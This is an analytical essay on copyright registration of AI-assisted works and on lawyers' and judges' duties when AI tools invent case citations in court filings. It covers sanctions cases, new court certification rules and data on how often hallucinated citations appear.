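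This reasoning depends on how well the software follows instructions. The brief expressly sets aside newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit a picture step by step in plain English. Suppose an illustrator tells such a model to lower the lamp, turn the woman's face to the left and leave everything else alone, and it does so. After a hundred such changes, the illustrator's role is much closer to that of the man with the maps than to a patron's. An author needs control over the details, and a model that follows instructions more closely can provide it. Better AI could therefore strengthen a prompter's claim to copyright, even though it weakens the biologist's claim to have invented a protein.

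### Where the Office has drawn the line

In September 2022 Kristina Kashtanova applied to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel. She had written the text herself and made the pictures with Midjourney, which her application did not mention. The Copyright Office registered the whole book, then learned from press coverage that she had used Midjourney. In February 2023 it said it would cancel the certificate and issue a narrower one covering the text and her selection and arrangement of the words and images, but not the individual images. A rival therefore could not reprint the book but could probably copy a single picture.

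Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations* shows how thin this kind of protection can be. She generated the text with ChatGPT and, according to her lawyer, adjusted almost every line. The Office refused registration, then granted it on appeal in April 2024, but only for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI text. As The Fashion Law notes, she probably couldn't stop somebody who rearranged that text.

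A picture can qualify in the same way. *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which the Office registered in January 2025, consists of AI-generated material. Kent Keirsey made it by repeatedly marking one area of the image and having the software regenerate only that area. He could show a series of decisions about what went where, and the Office accepted this selection and arrangement as authorship, even though a machine had rendered every piece.

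To make the image *Suryast*, Ankit Sahni gave an app his own photograph, a Van Gogh painting to imitate and a setting for how strongly to apply the style. The US Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register the image in December 2023 because the app had determined how to combine these inputs, though Sahni could still register the original photograph.

The hardest case is *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, chose an image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. His application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news and the examiner asked about his use of Midjourney. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. The Copyright Office offered to register his own additions if he would disclaim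 the Midjourney image. He declined, lost both requests for reconsideration and sued.

In court Allen argues that copyright requires only a spark of creativity, and that his many choices of subject, tone and composition easily supply one. He points out that photographers get copyright even when luck plays a large part. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, arranged the costume and controlled the light. The Office answers that the record contains no evidence that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last. After each prompt, Allen could only accept the whole image or try again.

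The comparison with photography helps Allen more than the Office acknowledges, since a landscape photographer doesn't decide the shape of the clouds either. But courts protect only what the photographer contributed and let others copy the rest, which is close to the partial registration Allen turned down. Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The judge must interpret the statute independently but will normally defer to the Office on the facts, and the record concerns a 2022 version of Midjourney. A win for the Office might therefore have little bearing on today's tools.

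### Countries that protect more

Since 1988, British law has allowed copyright in works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Protection lasts for 50 years after the work is made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that covered whether to abolish the provision.

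The British rule still attaches a name to the work but requires much less of the person named. Someone who sets up a program and never looks at the results could qualify. People also have less reason to hide the machine's role, because they can have a copyright either way, and Britain has no registration form on which to hide it. The American rule gives people more reason both to work on the output and to exaggerate how much they did.

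In China, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in November 2023 that a man named Li had copyright in an image he generated with Stable Diffusion, and that another man had infringed it by posting the image online. The court treated Li's choice of prompts and settings as a creative contribution, so Allen would have had a much better chance there. But the ruling may not settle Chinese law. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar cited by The Fashion Law, says other courts can easily reverse or ignore this court's decisions in the field.

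India's copyright office rejected an application that listed the app as the sole author of *Suryast*, but in November 2020 it registered the same picture with Sahni and the app as co-authors. Adding a human name was enough to get the app onto the certificate, though the office issued a notice of withdrawal a year later.

### What the rule gives people a reason to do

The American rule rewards people for working closely with AI output. Shupe adjusted nearly every line, so she almost certainly read the text, but she had no legal reason to ask whether it was true or harmful. The Copyright Office does not judge the quality of a work, and copyright does not protect facts. Suppose a publisher has an AI system write a guide to wild mushrooms, and an editor reorders the chapters and rewrites the introductions. The editor's part could qualify for registration even if the guide calls a poisonous mushroom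 edible. The rule makes it more likely that somebody looks at the substance, which is one condition for meaningful review, but it gives that person no reason to stop a dangerous error.

The rule also has no effect on people who don't need a copyright. A company rarely cares who copies last week's advertisement, and the author of a fake news story wants people to copy it. Even Allen can sell his picture without a registration, though he cannot readily stop other people from selling Midjourney's original image. 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* reports that he planned to sell oil-print reproductions.

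The rule gives people who do want copyright a reason to hide their use of AI. An applicant who discloses it gets a narrower certificate, or none, while one who doesn't will probably get a full certificate and the presumption that everything on it is true. Kashtanova had such a certificate for about five months. Allen might well have received one if his picture had not won a prize. In both cases the Office learned about the AI from the news, but reporters are unlikely to cover many of the half a million applications it receives each year.

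Some applicants fail to disclose AI-generated material without meaning to deceive the Copyright Office. The Office's 2023 guidance, reprinted in the Copyright Society's *The Copyright Office First Two AI Reports* (2025), mentions applicants who had not disclosed such material but had named the AI tool in the title or acknowledgments. People trying to fool an examiner would not name the tool. These applicants probably didn't know it mattered, and the Office had not yet told them.

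The figures since then are hard to interpret. The Office had registered well over 100 works containing AI-generated material by February 2024, hundreds by January 2025, and thousands by January 2026, so disclosure is clearly increasing. But if applications kept arriving at their usual rate, the Office received about 1.4 million between the 2023 guidance and January 2026, and the disclosed works are probably less than 1% of the total. That seems low given how many people write and draw with AI. Some of the gap must come from works with only trivial AI material and from disclosures that led to refusals, but concealment would produce the same numbers. Cancellations don't help much in measuring concealment either, because the Office can only cancel a registration if it finds out about the undisclosed material.

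As with patents, concealment is most likely to be discovered in a lawsuit, so the risk worries the owner of a valuable film much more than the owner of a stock illustration. Proof that a machine made the copied part could end the claim. The copyright owner has less to lose than a patent owner, though, because someone who conceals an AI image may lose the registration but not the copyright in the human parts.

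There is still a good case for the rule. The D.C. Circuit observed that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so offering them copyright would not produce more art, and that people can still get copyright for what they make with AI. If a studio generates a whole film automatically, competitors may be able to copy it freely, so a studio that wants to stop them needs writers, designers and editors who make real choices. This gives studios a commercial reason to keep paying people for creative work, which they would lose if AI output qualified for copyright on its own. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office recommended against changing the law.

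It is less certain how much human work the rule encourages. Copyright requires only a little creativity, and a competitor looking at a finished film usually can't tell which frames are free to copy. A studio might therefore get most of the practical protection it wants with modest human editing and a vague disclaimer. The incentive should be stronger for a recurring cartoon character, because the studio needs to own the drawing itself and could lose years of sales if a court finds that the drawing has no human author.

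## Court filings: what the signature certifies and who must do the reading

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for all of it, including any parts that a colleague or an AI system wrote. Unlike copyright applicants, lawyers don't have to separate their own work from the machine's under Rule 11, the signature rule for civil cases in the US federal trial courts.

### What Rule 11 asks of the signer

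Whoever signs a pleading, written motion or other paper certifies that:

1. the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or needlessly raising its costs;
2. its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a non-frivolous argument for changing the law;
3. its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation if the filing identifies them as such;
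4. its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence or, if the filing says so, reasonably rest on belief or a lack of information.

A brief that relies on an invented case breaches the second of these, because an invented case isn't existing law.

Judges decide whether a signer's inquiry was reasonable by comparing it with what a competent lawyer would have done. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), all the lawyers sanctioned by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas stressed that they had acted in good faith, but the judge answered that this was no defence.

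How far a signer may rely on another lawyer is less obvious. The committee that rewrote the rule in 1983 said that relying on another member of the bar was one of the factors affecting what is reasonable. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore had signed papers in his firm's name that alleged a forgery. The trial court found that the allegation had no basis and that he had not investigated it properly, and it divided a $100,000 sanction between him and the firm. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could sanction only LeFlore, because the signer's duty is personal and cannot be delegated, even to a partner. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in all but exceptional cases, but judges still cite *Pavelic* for the signer's own duty.

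A lawyer whose brief cites an invented case can end an opponent's motion for sanctions by deleting the citation within the 21 days allowed for withdrawing or correcting a filing. But a judge can also act without a motion, by ordering the lawyer to explain why the filing doesn't violate the rule. The 21-day period doesn't apply to these orders, which judges have used in several of the best-known AI cases.

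Courts disagree about what misconduct justifies a sanction that a judge imposes on their own initiative. According to the Kansas order, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires bad faith because the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the filing. Judges in the Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, Colorado and four other states, ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. A lawyer who signs a filing after carelessly trusting a colleague is therefore more likely to be sanctioned this way under Rule 11 in Kansas than in Manhattan.

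### The lawyer who signed in *Mata v. Avianca*

The first well-known case of AI-invented citations came from Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. The case moved to a federal court where his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise. Peter LoDuca, a colleague who was admitted there, signed the papers while Schwartz continued to do the work.

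In early 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a response, which cited several decisions that did not exist. LoDuca signed it without looking up any of the cases. He later told the judge that he had read it for flow and to check for large grammatical errors. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and had no particular reason to doubt him.

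Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find some of the cases, but neither man withdrew the citations. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, Schwartz got the text from ChatGPT, and LoDuca swore an affidavit attaching it, again without checking. In June 2023 Castel found that both had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He said the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca first raised the problem.

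Schwartz knew where the cases came from but could not sign the filing because of the court's rule about who may appear before it. LoDuca signed it as a nominal signatory and knew nothing about the research. Because of the rule, a second lawyer could have caught the error, but he only proofread the filing.

### Five signatures and no check in the Overstock case

Lexos, a patent owner, sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a website's cursor. Five lawyers signed two briefs for Lexos in July 2025. Sandeep Seth, who had practised for more than thirty years, was chiefly responsible for both. Lexos's technical expert had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image", and Overstock wanted the court to exclude his testimony. Seth asked ChatGPT for supporting cases twice. The second time, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order ruling in his favour. He said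 the final illnesses of his mother and aunt had distracted him. He did not tell the other lawyers that he had used ChatGPT.

The brief's citations were wrong in several ways. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge reading the brief had handled herself. The brief also attributed false quotations to real cases. One real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong definition, the opposite of what the brief claimed. A quick database search would expose *Hockett*, but somebody had to read and understand *Liquid Dynamics* to discover that the brief had misrepresented it.

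None of the other four signers did so. Michael Doell, a junior associate, added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes. Christopher Joe, the lead attorney, and Kenneth Kula, who was abroad on a family holiday when the briefs were filed, never looked at either one. David Cooper was *local counsel*, a member of the court's bar through whom the out-of-state lawyers had to file. He read both briefs on the day they were due but checked no citations, because none caught his attention. A sixth lawyer, the former lead attorney, was still listed as active on the docket more than a year after his death.

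Cooper's failure is the most instructive because he read what he signed. He had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier draft in the same case, so he wasn't inattentive by habit. But a signer who reads only the brief can catch only the mistakes that are visible in it, and an invented citation usually looks real.

Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI for court documents. The ban did not cover Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Joe did not tell the judge how the firm enforced it. The judge ordered Joe to set up procedures to ensure the firm's citations were accurate. She also found Seth's promise never to use AI for case law again insufficient, because the violation was using a tool he did not understand and failing to check what it produced.

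The judge found that all five signers had violated Rule 11, and remarked that Joe and Kula could have avoided the risk by not signing. The rule required only one signature. The other four made the brief look more thoroughly checked, but each signer seems to have assumed that someone else had checked it. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table attached to their reply. The judge didn't learn of them for several more months because the docket entries didn't indicate misconduct.

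### Local counsel who did not prepare the filing

Courts require local counsel partly so that someone who knows the court and answers to it takes responsibility for an outsider's work. In Kansas, local counsel must "participate meaningfully" in the case. But the arrangement encourages rubber-stamping, because the client has usually hired the outsider to do the thinking and local counsel may receive the brief only hours before the deadline.

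*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* was a fee dispute between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city over his attempts to finance a solar project. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted its briefs and a Mississippi lawyer who acted as local counsel, and both sides cited cases that did not exist. All four lawyers had signed the briefs, according to FindLaw. The sanctions order shows that Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi took up the matter on her own initiative. An opponent is normally the most likely person to catch a fake citation, but that safeguard is weaker when both sides use AI carelessly.

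Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two from out of state from appearing in the district for two years. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* quotes her calling the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". She still fined the local lawyers less than the drafters.

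A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in autumn 2026. The judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct because a brief cited AI-invented authorities, but sanctioned only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

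| Case | Signer who had not checked | What the signer did | Outcome for that signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | LoDuca, the drafter's colleague | Read for flow and grammar | Shared a $5,000 penalty with the drafter and the firm |
| *Lexos*, Kansas, 2026 | Joe and Kula, senior lawyers | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine each; the drafter paid $5,000 and lost permission to appear in the court |
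| *Lexos*, Kansas, 2026 | Cooper, local counsel | Read the briefs but not the cases | Fined |
| *Lexos*, Kansas, 2026 | Doell, junior associate | Made minor edits | Violation found, no fine |
| *Withers*, Mississippi, 2026 | Two local counsel | Signed briefs that others had drafted | $1,000 fine each and removal from the case |
| Delaware, 2026 | Local counsel | Received the brief at the last minute | Violation found, no sanction |

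None of these judges accepted that trusting a colleague satisfied the signer's duty. They differed over the penalty, but generally imposed lighter penalties for failing to check someone else's work than for producing unchecked work. That difference is fair as a measure of blame, since the drafter knew that the citations came from a machine. It is less satisfactory as a way to get filings checked, because the second signer is valuable only as a check on the first, and a lighter penalty gives that signer less reason to do the checking.

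Doell's treatment is easier to defend. His superiors had not asked him to review the substance, and Seth had decades more experience. Doell could have looked up the cases, but he had little practical power to stop the brief. The Delaware lawyer had more power, because local counsel can usually refuse to file or ask for more time. If late delivery becomes an excuse, out-of-state lawyers will have little reason to send drafts earlier.

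Refusing to sign doesn't always protect a lawyer either. The Kansas judge cited *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a 2025 case from Oklahoma. In that case, a lawyer of record who had not signed paid $2,000, twice as much as a colleague who had signed without reviewing the filing. The *Mattox* court held that responsibility under Rule 11 extends to every attorney of record. On that view, a lawyer has to leave the case to avoid responsibility.

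### Whether someone else can do the checking

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided in July 2026, a California appeals court held that a lawyer must personally read the cases cited in a filing. This applies even though lawyers have always delegated work to assistants, and checking a quotation against its source requires care more than legal training. *Reason* published long extracts from the decision.

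Del Biaggio's lawyer, Floyd, used AI to add quotations to an appeal brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them. She had checked every source in an earlier draft, but after a short exchange with him she thought he had already verified the additions. Nobody had verified them, and some of the quotations were fictitious.

Floyd blamed a communication error. The court replied that his plan "would have been inappropriate even if it had not gone awry", because he had never intended to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them. Guidance from the State Bar of California, which Floyd said he followed, requires a lawyer to review AI output before submitting it to the court, and a 2025 California decision had already held that lawyers must read the authorities they cite. The court also thought he should have been suspicious of the quotations, which matched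 exactly what he wanted to argue and which he had not found when he researched the same question in the trial court.

A paralegal can confirm that a case exists and that the quoted words are in it. But there is a good reason to make the lawyer do the reading: someone who knows the argument is better placed to notice that a case is suspiciously helpful, or that a real case supports the other side. Lawyers charge more than paralegals, so the client may pay more under this rule. The rule doesn't forbid a paralegal's check, and a sensible firm would use both, because a lawyer hurrying through a long list of cases may well miss a wrong page number that a fresh reader would catch.

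Floyd made things worse by waiting more than three months after the opponents' motion for sanctions alerted him to the problem. His letter withdrawing the misstatements arrived a few days before oral argument. The court ordered him to pay $1,500. *Del Biaggio* relied on California law and the lawyer's duty of candour, so it does not bind federal courts. The Second Circuit reached a similar position under Rule 11 in *Park v. Kim* (2024), which the Kansas order quotes. It said that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist.

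England has much the same duty without a rule like Rule 11. In June 2025 the High Court heard two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister's written grounds for a homeless claimant's case cited five authorities that did not exist. She denied having used AI, and the court did not accept her explanation of where they came from. In the other, a man suing Qatar National Bank had used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor relied on that research in court documents without verifying it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

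The court said that lawyers must check any AI research they rely on, even if someone else did it, and compared this to relying on a trainee's work. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the most serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. It thought that guidance alone had failed, and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps. English lawyers therefore have a comparable personal duty, which comes from their obligations to the court and their professional rules and doesn't depend on who signs the filing.

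### Orders and rules that spell out the check

After *Mata*, some American judges began to require a separate statement about AI. At least 14 federal trial courts had adopted an AI rule by November 2023, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023). The requirements vary widely. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI (Yeary, 2026). Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania asks filers to identify which portions AI generated, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

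*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), issued by Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires parties to state in every filing whether its drafters used generative AI. If they did, everyone who contributed to the drafting must certify that a person reviewed any language the AI wrote and that the citations refer to real authorities. Disclosure alone would show the judge and the opponent where to look without making the filer check anything. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party can file it again.

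Her order puts the burden on the drafters, whereas Rule 11 puts it on the signers. Under her order, Seth would have had to disclose in writing that he used ChatGPT in the Overstock case, and any colleague who looked at the certificate would have had a reason to check his citations. Joe, Kula and Cooper, who drafted nothing, would not have had to certify anything. The order also lets "the filer or another human" review the AI's language, which appears to permit the kind of paralegal check that the court in *Del Biaggio* found inadequate. One of its sample certificates is stricter because it requires counsel of record to have reviewed every cited authority, but the samples are only illustrations.

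Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515 in May 2026 so that a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*, reports that the change took effect on June 15 and that courts may respond to violations by striking documents, dismissing proceedings or awarding fees. The signer must vouch for the citations whether or not AI was used, so courts don't need to decide whether a spell-checker or a search engine with AI features counts as "using AI". Connecticut's state judges instead adopted an AI-specific duty in June 2026, requiring filers to verify independently any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

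### The Tenth Circuit's rule and the argument that it is unnecessary

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified the cited authorities and quotations. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes it as covering filings that use AI.

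The fullest account of the requirements is *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), in which the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ summarizes the court's materials and a Reuters report. A person must check that every source exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The last check matters most for a real case like *Liquid Dynamics*, which would pass the first. The rules also prohibit filings meant to cause delay or needless expense, and require factual statements to have support in the record.

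The court can impose penalties on its own initiative or at an opponent's request, and on the lawyer, the client or both. It may:

- disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal;
- impose a fine or make the offender pay the other side's resulting costs, including lawyers' fees;
- begin disciplinary proceedings, which can end in a reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to practise before the court.

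A client can lose an appeal because of a citation the client never saw. Rule 11 protects clients somewhat more, since a judge cannot fine a represented party for its lawyer's bad legal arguments, though the judge can still dismiss the case. The risk of losing an appeal this way gives clients a reason to ask how their lawyers use AI, but many wouldn't know what to ask.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a similar rule in 2023. It would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy. Lawyers objected. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the proposal well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned that it might invite *satellite litigation*, or side disputes about whether a lawyer had used AI and described the use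 correctly. The court dropped the plan in 2024. Some trial courts within its territory adopted AI rules anyway. The Eastern District of Texas already had one when it announced a revision in October 2025, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025).

The objectors were right that courts can already punish unchecked work, and two courts did so in February without needing an AI rule. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 for not verifying an AI-drafted reply brief and for being less than forthcoming when asked about it. The Tenth Circuit made another lawyer pay $1,000 towards her opponent's legal costs. Its judges said that confirming the existence and meaning of cited cases is a lawyer's "fundamental duty" (Colorado Politics, 2026).

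The Tenth Circuit had also used its existing powers in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), against RaShonna Moore, who had no lawyer. Her brief in a job discrimination appeal cited eleven cases that the judges couldn't find. They ordered her to explain, and her explanation cited another invented case. The court rejected her appeal on its merits and said it would also have dismissed it as a sanction. It said there was "nothing inherently problematic" about using generative AI in legal work, and directed her to certify under penalty of perjury that the citations in any future filing were real.

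A person in Moore's position has a strong reason to get her citations right, but she may lack the training to tell whether a case supports her argument and may not have access to the databases that lawyers use. A certificate that names the required steps could help her more than it helps an experienced lawyer, who should already know them, but it cannot give her the expertise she lacks.

An appeals court also has a technical reason to want its own rule. Rule 11 applies in trial courts, and the federal appellate rules require a signature without listing what it certifies, so the judges in *Moore* had to rely on their inherent powers and on a rule that briefs must cite supporting authority. The new rule gives appeals in the Tenth Circuit something close to Rule 11's list, so the objection that it is redundant is weaker there than it would be in a trial court.

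Chris Wolpert, the court's clerk, gave a simpler reason when the court proposed the rule in September. He acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи, створені за допомогою* (2026). The proposal drew only a few comments, in contrast to the opposition in the Fifth Circuit.

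A specific certificate is probably worth having, mainly because it is harder to sign falsely in good faith. A lawyer can persuade themselves that trusting a colleague of 25 years was a reasonable inquiry. It's harder to believe that a human has verified every quotation when nobody has opened the cases, and a false statement on that point is easy to prove. But busy lawyers may come to attach the certificate as automatically as the word count statement. Seth's co-signers already had a duty to check, and a certificate might not have changed what they did that afternoon.

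### Judges who signed orders containing AI errors

The same failure occurred in the rulings of two federal judges in 2025. In July, Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix after defence lawyers pointed out misstated outcomes and quotations that were not in the cited cases. The same month, Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and misquoted the law.

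Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge said that the draft had gone onto the public docket before the office's usual review, which would have included a citation check. Both offices had a review procedure and the expertise to carry it out, but each order still went out under the judge's name.

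A judge's signature has more immediate force than a lawyer's. An opponent and a judge can catch a bad brief before it affects anyone, whereas Wingate's order suspended parts of a state law as soon as he issued it. Yet Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, and nobody can fine them for failing to read a draft. The main checks are the losing party, who can ask for a correction or appeal, and the embarrassment of withdrawing an order.

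In *It is Certainly no Longer so*, a post on a workers' compensation blog, Langham (2026) described a recent conversation with another judge who knew about AI incidents in their own courthouse but knew less about those elsewhere. Langham found this surprising, given how widely the news had covered them. Judge Wingate responded with practical steps, saying that a second law clerk would now independently review every draft before it reached him and that staff would attach printed copies of the cited cases. The printouts make a missing case obvious to whoever assembles the file and put the real ones in front of the judge before he signs.

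## Court filings: whether penalties have stopped unchecked AI work

Judges have fined lawyers for AI-invented citations since *Mata* in June 2023. If the fines made signers check their work, such citations should have become rarer, but known cases multiplied until around the start of 2026 and have declined only since then. The best record of them is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025 because he could find little data. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

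### What the database counts

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He counts a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material an AI system had made up, and if it discussed the AI use more than in passing. The material is usually an invented citation, but it can be a false quotation or a wrong account of a real case. He generally leaves out accusations that no court endorsed, with some exceptions.

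The database therefore misses any fake citation that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about it, or that the judge silently ignored. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on October 10 were American.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They also sign their filings, but they have no law licence to lose and often no access to a legal database. In one version of the database of these cases, 50 entries covered rulings dated December 3 to 15, 2025. Self-represented people were responsible for 31, lawyers for 18 and a judge for one. Only five of the 18 lawyer entries recorded a fine or an order to pay costs. Most of the others recorded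 a warning, a referral to the bar or no penalty.

### How far the numbers have fallen

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The count fell 19% from the first quarter to the third. The fourth-quarter count is incomplete because the quarter had over five weeks left and rulings can take a while to reach the database. The database's total grew by 150 between October 10 and late November. At most 117 of those were fourth-quarter rulings, so at least 33 were older decisions added late.

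The counts for previous quarters have probably grown in the same way. Earlier in 2026, Charlotin described a plateau of "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter" (quoted in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*), but the first quarter's count is now 462. The third quarter's count of 376 may rise too.

The dates are also those of the rulings, which can come months after the filings. The Kansas judge in the Overstock case ruled in February 2026 on briefs from July 2025. Some cases logged in mid-2026 must likewise concern documents that people wrote in 2025 with that year's AI models.

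Nobody knows how many court filings AI helps to write, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by a company that sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the 40 million include many cases in which nobody used AI or filed a brief.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* offers a better clue. It describes a study of complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, in Santa Clara County, California. In 2022 almost none of the complaints examined looked as if AI had helped to draft them, but by 2026 over a third did. Complaints mostly set out facts, so this doesn't show how many AI-assisted filings cite cases. In a Law360 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026,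 up from 80% a year earlier. AI use clearly grew while the number of known failures fell, so the rate of known failures per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen by more than 19%.

### Better models, awareness, sanctions or silence

There are several possible reasons for the decline, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Better AI models | Fewer invented cases from lawyers and self-represented people alike, whatever the local penalties |
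| Greater awareness | The biggest improvement among people who follow legal news, who are mostly lawyers |
| Fear of sanctions | A bigger fall among lawyers than among others, and the biggest in strict courts |
| Judges no longer writing about it | Fewer rulings but just as many fake citations, with minor incidents vanishing first |

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". The main experiment on this point only partly supports him. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o,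 then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

The models improved enormously, then got somewhat worse, but the number of court cases did not follow the same path. About 90% of the decisions in the database at the end of 2025 dated from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A model with a very low error rate had been available since 2024, so growing use must have outweighed the improvement. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to check. The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so it can't show whether the models of 2026 explain the recent fall.

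Awareness of the risk is hard to separate from fear of sanctions, because many lawyers learn about the risk by reading about a colleague's fine. Comparing lawyers with self-represented people, who usually receive a warning, would help. The quarterly totals combine the two groups, but a researcher could separate them because the database records who used the AI and what kind of error resulted. If the numbers fell just as steeply among self-represented people, better models would be the likelier cause.

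That comparison would need to account for the growing number of people who represent themselves. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that self-represented people's share of federal civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also estimated that AI-generated text in self-represented people's filings rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law published a critique arguing that the study relies on questionable AI-detection software and neglects other causes of self-representation, such as the economy.

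There is little evidence about whether judges have stopped writing about the problem. A judge who has seen ten fake citations might understandably disregard the eleventh. Technical changes can also make the number of cases appear to fall. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that an automatic search for these cases on Westlaw, a legal database, stopped working when the wording of Westlaw's warning notice changed.

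Better models and tools seem the most likely main cause. Judges were already fining lawyers throughout 2025 while the cases multiplied, so fines alone don't explain why the trend changed. But the evidence is too limited to rule out that the other causes contributed.

### Errors that survive a citation check

The fall could also mean that AI errors have become harder to notice. A November 2026 law.com report, which Robert cites on the decline, raises the possibility that subtler errors are replacing fake citations. The Fifth Circuit had said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

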